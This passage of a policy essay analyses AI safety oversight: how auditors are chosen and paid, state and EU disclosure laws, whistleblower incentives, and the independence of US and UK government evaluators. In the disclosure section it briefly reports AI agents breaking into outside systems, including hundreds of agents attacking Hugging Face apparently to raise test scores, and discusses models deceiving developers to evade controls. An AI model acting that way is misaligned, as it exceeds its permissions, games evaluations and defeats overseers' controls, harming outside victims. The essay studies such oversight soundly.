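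| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central fund | The plant and the regulator |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | A board committee in full, the public with redactions |

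The accord resembles the failed Gujarat system in how evaluators are chosen and paid, and the government sees less than it did in Gujarat. AI evaluators may still prove more honest than Gujarat's auditors. Many are non-profits, and a well-known group such as METR would lose a valuable reputation if it missed or hid something serious. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but say recent American history shows that this isn't enough without oversight.

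OpenAI's existing pilots also show how loosely a company could interpret the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as supporting its commitments. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers, which is close to what the accord calls for. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

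### Levies and assigned auditors

Two changes would bring the accord closer to the Gujarat experiment. First, every large developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, into a fund that pays the auditors. If each of the six signatories contributed $5 million a year, the fund would receive $30 million a year, and each contribution would be a very small expense for the company. Second, a government body or a lottery would assign the auditors.

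A developer can still choose a lenient auditor if a levy pays for the audit but nobody assigns the auditor. Assigned auditors still have to collect their fees from the companies they have just criticised unless a levy pays them. Duflo and colleagues likewise expected their own reforms to work better together than apart, but their experiment didn't test a levy, because money raised for the study paid the auditors. Companies that pay a levy may demand a say in how the fund spends it. American drug companies, for example, pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines, and they negotiate with the regulator every five years over how quickly it will review them.

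Having the government assign auditors is also risky, because the government may be the developer's customer, funder or opponent in court. Officials could send a friendly auditor to a favoured supplier and a hostile one to a company in Anthropic's position. A public lottery among qualified auditors would prevent this, and would also stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Officials would still decide who qualified, so the criteria would need to be public and open to challenge.

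The fund's rules would also have to specify who reads the reports. The simplest rule would be to send the full report to the government evaluator and the board committee at the same time, so that the developer couldn't edit it first, and to publish a version without trade secrets or instructions for attackers. Developers could agree to all of this voluntarily, but any of them could leave after a bad audit. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

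## Disclosure laws and protection for employees who report

Illinois's audit requirement belongs to a small group of laws that oblige developers to disclose safety information. The EU's AI Act is the oldest and strictest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois act's duties start a year later.

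| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| What they must disclose | Risk assessments, test results, serious incidents | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, critical incidents | Same as California | Same, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 |
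| To whom | The AI Office | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| When | Notice during development, a report by release, then incidents | By release, then incidents within 15 days | By release, then incidents within 72 hours | By release, then incidents within 72 hours |
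| Power to demand documents or test | Both | Neither | Neither, but the office may add reporting rules | Neither |
| Maximum fine for false statements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's duties for the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that a later law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027. That delay does not affect the duties in the table.

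Most leading developers meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company to refuse. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale, explaining which risks the company considered, how it tested for them and why it found them acceptable. The report should include a random sample of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials see some material the company did not pick. A company that refuses to sign must prove its compliance another way and can expect more questions.

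The three state laws share most of their wording. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly summarise its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. *Catastrophic risk* means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

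California and New York both started with tougher bills. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations.

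### What compulsion adds

A legal deadline makes late disclosure a violation. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card nearly three months after releasing the model, and critics could only complain. A large developer that did this today would violate SB 53 if the model was above the law's computing-power threshold. Because the law sets that threshold, the developer could not avoid the deadline by deciding for itself that a model was not a "frontier" model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

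The state laws also let the attorney general sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework. A developer that weakens its framework, as xAI did in 2025, has 30 days to publish and justify the change. The drawback is that developers are bound only by what they promise, so a lawyer who reads SB 53 will advise writing "may notify" instead of "will notify". Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded were already that vague.

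OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the July 2026 break-ins by their AI agents before the public knew, according to a Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By then, developers had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year, and the Commission was days away from gaining the power to fine them. But both cases had outside victims, so the companies also had reasons other than the law to come forward.

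Regulators can also compel answers from companies that never volunteered to cooperate. The AI Office sent its first formal questions on safety to about ten developers, including Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq says the questions covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models already on sale. CAISI has no agreements with Chinese developers and would have had to rely on their goodwill for the same answers.

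Legal authority did not at first give the EU better access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes the situation in May 2026, when the duties applied but the enforcement powers did not. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still had no access to that company's Mythos model. AISI had already tested Mythos, despite having no legal powers. It had skilled staff and a record of keeping secrets, while the Commission could not yet say who would handle a model or how they would protect it.

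etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it need not rely on developers' statements. Lawfare describes the AI Office's current unit as small and cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with developers, and it reserves formal powers for cases where these aren't enough.

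### Where the duties fall short

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as incidents. The first two are the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

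The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so only the last category seems to fit. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to raise their test scores and did not make a catastrophe more likely. California's lawyers could reply that 700 agents cooperating in a break-in is exactly the kind of incident the law was meant to cover. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one doesn't, the state may never learn there was anything to dispute. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadline doesn't help when a developer decides an incident needn't be reported.

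The thresholds create another gap. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million a year must report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But all three state laws impose their main fines only on large developers, so this company would not face those fines for ignoring these duties. Computing power is also a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.

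Models used only inside a company are the hardest case for the EU, because the AI Act applies to models placed on the European market and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover a model its developer never releases. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower view, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but that they will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the AI Office gains authority over an internal model only after the model has done some damage, and developers may well challenge even that authority in court.

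The state laws handle internal models better, because they require a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it. But the summary only has to cover "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that has made none has nothing to report, and the incentive not to test applies in full. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and the state can punish it for departing from that description, but the company decides what the description says. The EU goes further by requiring developers to test their models, including by attacking them.

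State officials also have few ways to check the information they receive. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer spends an afternoon looking for biological hazards and truthfully reports that it found none. To show that the report is misleading, the state would need to know how short the test was, but the Office of Emergency Services cannot demand the logs or run its own test. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but says that OpenAI responded to them with public documents and redacted messages.

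Illinois's auditors should see more, because the law gives them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer may, however, make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the problems seen in Gujarat. The auditor mainly reports whether the developer complied with the law, and a developer with an undemanding framework can comply while running a dangerous model. The state sees the report only after the developer has removed what it considers sensitive.

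The fines are also small. In the earlier example, a developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught would report a hazard that led to a $40 million withdrawal only if the fine for concealing it exceeded $160 million. The state maximum of $3 million is about a fiftieth of that. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be large enough for any developer with turnover above about $5.3 billion, if officials were willing to impose it.

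### Federal rules and bills

The United States briefly required some AI developers to report to the federal government. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. Developers would have declared any large training run planned for the next six months, then answered the department's questions within 30 days.

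This would have given officials the developer's own test results and notice of a model before it existed, both of which voluntary agreements usually leave out. Because the duty rested on an executive order, the next president could end it alone. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill comes closer than any other American proposal to giving a government evaluator the power to test models.

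A later bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, relies on private auditors instead. The federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing would let the government exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but each developer would still choose its own auditor from those licensed. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

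The state laws may not last in their present form. IAPP notes that a White House executive order seeks to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A Pentagon contract with strict secrecy terms could therefore prevent California from obtaining some information.

### Britain's choice

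In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but testing in Britain is still voluntary. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government's approach could eventually include legislation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he also defended the present system, saying AISI already tests recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

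Narayan's evidence gives the voluntary system limited support. It shows that three developers supply their main models, but it doesn't cover other companies, models kept in-house or the companies' own test records. Good access today also doesn't address the Commons committee's complaint, which was about what happens when a developer stops cooperating.

A disclosure law enforced by AISI could still make developers less candid, since they talk to AISI's staff partly because those staff can't punish them. If a bad result could lead to a fine, companies would send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring notice, access and a full list of tests, but giving enforcement to a different body.

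A British law would also have to define what developers must submit. eWeek points out that testing a base model is different from testing an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. AISI's tests in July 2026 went wrong because agents had open internet access. A law that covered only the base model would miss much of that danger, but no one could run all the tests needed to cover every combination of model and tools.

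### What Boeing kept from its regulator

American aviation law gives the FAA far more power than any AI evaluator has. Boeing misled the agency about the 737 MAX even though lying to a federal agency is a crime and an aircraft maker must prove that a new design is safe before the FAA will let it carry passengers.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to work at much lower speeds. Boeing's chief technical pilot learned of the change but did not tell the FAA group that decides on pilot training. The group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manuals, so most pilots had never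 heard of it.

Boeing also had an unfavourable test result, which it did not give the FAA. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after MCAS forced their noses down, killing 346 people.

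In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal fine. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Before the 737 MAX crashes, however, there was little chance that anyone would discover the omission, and Boeing was certain to save money on training. A duty to disclose had little effect when the FAA did not know which questions to ask.

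The Boeing case shows that a regulator with the power to ground an aircraft can still miss a result in the company's files. One case can't show how much more Boeing would have hidden without the law. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent it. The House committee found that several of them knew about the simulator result and did not pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

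### The price of an insider's silence

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) helps explain why people in this position stay quiet. In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent, which the supervisor can hide but not forge, and the agent can pay to keep it hidden. Tirole shows that to get the evidence, the principal must make reporting it worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay for silence.

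In AI, the government is the principal, the developer is the agent, and an employee who has seen a bad test result is in the supervisor's position. The employee is worse off than the supervisor in the model, because the developer already pays their salary and can fire them.

Suppose an engineer has a log proving that a model is dangerous. If the engineer reports it, there is a one-in-three chance that the company will retaliate and no court will make up the $3 million in lost shares and pay, so the expected loss is $1 million. If the engineer stays quiet, a promotion and new shares will bring in $2 million. Reporting therefore has an expected cost of $3 million, and without a reward, only an engineer who values telling the truth at more than that will report. Perfect legal protection would lower the cost to $2 million, because the engineer would still give up the promotion and new shares.

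A reward could cover the rest. In cases that bring in more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects. The same percentage of a $1 million state fine would be at most $300,000, which is small compared with an engineer's equity in a leading developer. A tenth of a $300 million European fine would be $30 million, but the AI Act offers no rewards. Large rewards could also attract exaggerated claims. Tirole's model excludes this problem by assuming that nobody can fake the evidence.

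A developer has to pay more to keep a hazard secret when more employees have evidence of it. If disclosure would cost the developer $40 million, it could in principle pay a single engineer almost that much to stay quiet. If ten engineers have a log showing the hazard, the developer has to pay all of them and can offer no more than $4 million each on average. A reward of $5 million would then be enough to persuade one of them to report. A developer can respond by letting fewer people see bad results, so an evaluator should ask who has access to test records. Tirole's model also implies that leniency towards a company that admits a hazard lowers the reward needed to persuade an employee to report, because the company has less to lose and will pay less to hide the hazard.

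### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

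OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar powers. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In Tirole's terms, the company had been paying employees for silence with shares they already owned. The threat may have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because anyone who stayed quiet kept their shares.

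That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

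### What the law now protects

SB 53 addresses part of the letter's complaint. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Nor may it use a contract to prevent such a report, so OpenAI could not enforce its old exit agreement to block one. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and brief directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report.

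If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because a company's motives are often unclear, and an employee would find them very hard to prove. For example, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said a memo he had sent the board about poor security was part of the reason, which OpenAI denied.

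The protection applies only to *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a hazard may not qualify. Contractors are not covered because the legislature removed them from the bill, even though outside specialists do much of the industry's testing. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly if they report a violation of the law.

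SB 53 also protects covered employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The US government's own testers count as a federal authority, but AISI, METR and newspapers do not. SB 53 therefore wouldn't protect an OpenAI employee in San Francisco for telling AISI that they think it received a misleading report.

Illinois copied most of these rules. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the state also amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports that a developer has violated the new Act. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law.

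In Europe, people who work with a developer can use the AI Office's secure online Whistleblower Tool, and the Commission promises to keep what they send confidential. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. They are protected even if their report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where the directive can't stop an employer from firing them for reporting.

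The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They could tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about serious dangers and security weaknesses as well as violations of law. Someone whose employer retaliated could get their job back with double the lost pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. The bill offers no reward, so on Tirole's account it would make reporting less risky without reducing what employees gain by staying silent.

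### What employees said in 2026

Employees of AI developers spoke out several times in 2026, mostly about their companies' values and decisions. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter saying that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Because he did not describe a failed test or a particular model, an evaluator could use the letter as a reason to ask Anthropic more questions, but not to decide which questions to ask.

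Later that month, hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI, some of them anonymously, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's own Pentagon agreement, saying such questions had deserved more deliberation. These employees criticised business decisions that were already public, so they could speak without revealing secrets.

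Anonymous sources gave more specific information, but it was harder to check. One unnamed person close to Anthropic claimed that the US government had approved the release of the company's Fable 5. That person may have been right, but readers could not tell whether the source had seen a document or only heard about a meeting. The claim, if true, also strengthened Anthropic's position in its dispute with the government.

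### How much weight an insider's report can bear

An employee usually sees only part of the evidence. An engineer may know that a model failed a test in March without knowing that another team fixed the problem in April. Large developers divide their work among many teams, so the people most worried about a hazard may not have seen the safeguards.

Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hazard that its developer is hiding. An employee reports a hidden hazard 60% of the time, but there is also a 5% chance that someone misreads the evidence about a model without one and reports it anyway. Out of 1,000 models, officials would then receive about 30 correct reports and 48 mistaken ones, so a model that was reported would have a 39% chance of having a real hazard. This is far above the one-in-20 chance before the report and easily justifies an investigation, but it would be a poor basis for ordering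 a company to withdraw its model. If nobody reports anything, the chance of a hidden hazard falls only to about 2%.

Confidentiality is a further obstacle. Federal law lets an employee give trade secrets to a government official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, but this protection doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Staff who take part in the US government's classified tests can't describe them to a state attorney general unless both have security clearances. An employee who wants to prove that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen would have to copy the instructions, which creates a new danger.

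Evaluators can make it easier for employees to talk by privately interviewing many of them as a routine part of every assessment. The company will then find it much harder to trace a leak than if only one person had asked to speak to the evaluator. METR spoke to nine researchers during its investigation at OpenAI, but OpenAI had invited it in, and an evaluator that needs an invitation can't insist on seeing staff alone.

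An employee's report is most useful when it identifies a record that officials can request. If an employee reports that a model failed a particular biology test on a particular day, the AI Office can demand that result and fine the developer for a misleading answer, whereas AISI could only ask the developer for it.

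## Whether the government evaluator is independent and trusted

A developer or employee who reports a failed test to a government evaluator can't be sure what will happen next. The evaluator may not understand the result, may pass it to officials who are in a dispute with the company, or may lose the director who promised leniency. In the earlier example, a developer stopped reporting once it thought the chance of officials breaking their promise was above 27%. The American evaluator went through two directors between April and July 2026, so a developer had little reason to think that one director's promise would bind the next.

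The public depends on the evaluator too, because it can't see the tests and has to rely on whatever officials publish about them.

### CAISI's year

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI and lost the job four days later. The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the White House's feud with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Neither article quotes an official explanation.

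Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, replaced him. In May the announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered its removal while finishing the executive order on testing.

Shortly after Trump signed that order in June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. This account also comes from unnamed people. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied it, saying the whole administration was working closely together. CAISI kept testing, and the government published its assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July, so the halt was not complete.

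Fall resigned that month. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. CAISSI, as it was called by then, still had no permanent director in November.

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. The report relied on an unnamed White House official. An unnamed Commerce official added that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.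 The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is, but in all of them the White House is gaining control of the centre.

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

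### The case for secrecy and closeness

Security is a good reason to keep some test results secret, but a weak reason to withhold all of them. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the problem, and some of CAISI's tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in model testing. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a statement that CAISI had tested a model for three weeks and that the developer had then fixed two faults. Security is also a weak reason for the government's refusal to release any part of its testing framework.

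The White House official who described the October plan said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions. Some evidence supports this. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls but had little influence on the decision. In July the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Critics of the move feared that findings would be softened to suit the industry, according to the Associated Press. Others argued that being closer to decisions could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money.

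AISI shows that an evaluator can be close to those in power and still do useful work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. But advising a leader is different from taking orders about what to publish. A White House official who supervises the centre's staff can make sure the president hears a finding, but can also keep it from everyone else.

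### Capture, political use and lack of skill

An evaluator is *captured* when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. This can happen without bribery, because the evaluator needs the companies' goodwill to see the next model and hires from the same small group of specialists as they do. Those specialists may share the companies' assumptions about which risks matter. Capture can also make other developers less candid, since a company will hesitate to show its test records to people who used to work for its main rival or may soon do so.

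Outsiders would expect a captured evaluator to publish milder findings than independent testers do on the same models, let companies rewrite its reports, and lose many of its staff to those companies. Support from developers is harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's role and give it more resources. OpenAI may have done this because it values competent testers, or because it prefers CAISI to security agencies that could delay its launches.

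Fear of capture could also justify removing Burns, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. However, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. A director has more power than a head of safety, but concern about ties to developers in general would probably have led to a rule about recusal or shareholdings that applied to both men.

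The opposite danger is that officials use the evaluator against companies or countries they dislike. They might order tests only of those companies, publish their failures but not those of companies they favour, or release a result just before a decision it supports. A developer in dispute with the government would then have a strong reason to give the evaluator as little information as possible.

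The July assessment of GLM-5.2 fits part of this pattern. It appeared after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, and while the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models, a debate described in Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The content is less suspicious than the timing. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the model's safeguards allow it to help with cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. But it also calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable openly downloadable model at its release, and potentially harder to hijack than other openly downloadable Chinese models. An agency producing propaganda would probably have left those findings out. The decision to publish only this assessment could also be innocent, because a report reveals less about a model that anyone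 can download and test for weaknesses.

The third failure, which is easier to overlook, is that the evaluator lacks the expertise to notice what a developer has left out. Suppose a developer submits three biology tests and omits a fourth that any specialist would expect to see. An evaluator without a specialist won't know to ask for the missing test and will accept the submission as complete. The developer doesn't need to lie, and under the theory of disclosure, it has no reason to volunteer the fourth test, because nobody will treat its absence as suspicious.

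AI agents make such gaps harder to spot. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An evaluator has to check every step for harmful actions. If the evaluator doesn't know to ask for the full record, a developer can give it a truthful success rate that doesn't reveal those actions.

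An unskilled evaluator would probably repeat the developer's categories in its reports, ask few follow-up questions, and miss weaknesses that others soon find. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. That is a worrying sign, but CAISI's findings may have been classified, and it did find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington, but there may be too few of them, since AISI has more than three times as many staff.

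### Making vigilance pay

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how rewards affect a regulator's willingness to look for safety problems. In the model, the government licenses private regulators to check AI companies. A regulator can be thorough, which costs it 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or careless, which costs nothing and catches nobody. The companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to cut corners on safety to develop AI faster.

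The government can pay regulators in two ways. A *bounty* rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. The government pays a *vigilant incentive* to every regulator, but takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns when either payment is 1.2.

| What companies do | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
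|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave safely only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never behave safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

In the first row, which matters most, a thorough regulator deters these companies from cutting corners, so it finds no violations and never collects a bounty. Regulators therefore become careless, and the companies start cutting corners again. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and comes out 0.2 ahead, while a careless one loses the payment.

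For vigilance to pay in that case, the payment *g* must satisfy

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the careless and thorough regulators' profits before the payment, and *p*ₗ is the careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because two companies compete, and the regulator must catch both to keep its money. In the table *p*ₗ is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. If a careless regulator caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

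The other two rows show when the scheme fails. Once companies always behave safely, a careless regulator earns 1 more than a thorough one, so regulators become less thorough. If companies behave unsafely under any regulator, regulators have no incentive to be thorough either. Bova and colleagues also simulated regulators and companies that copy their more successful peers. With the vigilant incentive, many regulators became thorough when society would want companies to be safer, but some did not.

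They also compared this market with a government regulator that always tests thoroughly. The regulator deterred more unsafe behaviour but also slowed companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. The comparison assumes that a public body can be as good at detection as the best private ones, which is optimistic for an office with $10 million and no permanent director.

The model also makes the demanding assumptions that companies can see how hard the regulator is trying and that the government can discover what the regulator missed. Customers and rivals will expose some missed hazards after a launch, but rare or concealed ones may never come to light. The model leaves out regulatory capture, although Bova and colleagues warn that companies' rewards to a friendly regulator could outweigh anything the government offers.

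CAISI is a public body that earns no profit, so the model applies to it only by analogy. The model still suggests that Congress shouldn't judge the centre by how many hazards it reports, because few reports may mean that developers expect to be caught and are taking more care. But copying the model's penalty would be a mistake, because cutting a public evaluator's budget after it misses a hazard would make it more likely to miss the next one. A public inquiry into each serious miss would put pressure on the evaluator's managers without reducing its ability to test.

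### Protecting the evaluator

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains parts of most of the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What the bill provides |
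|---|---|---|
| Mandate in statute | An official can abolish or redirect the centre | A legal basis within NIST, but only for five years |
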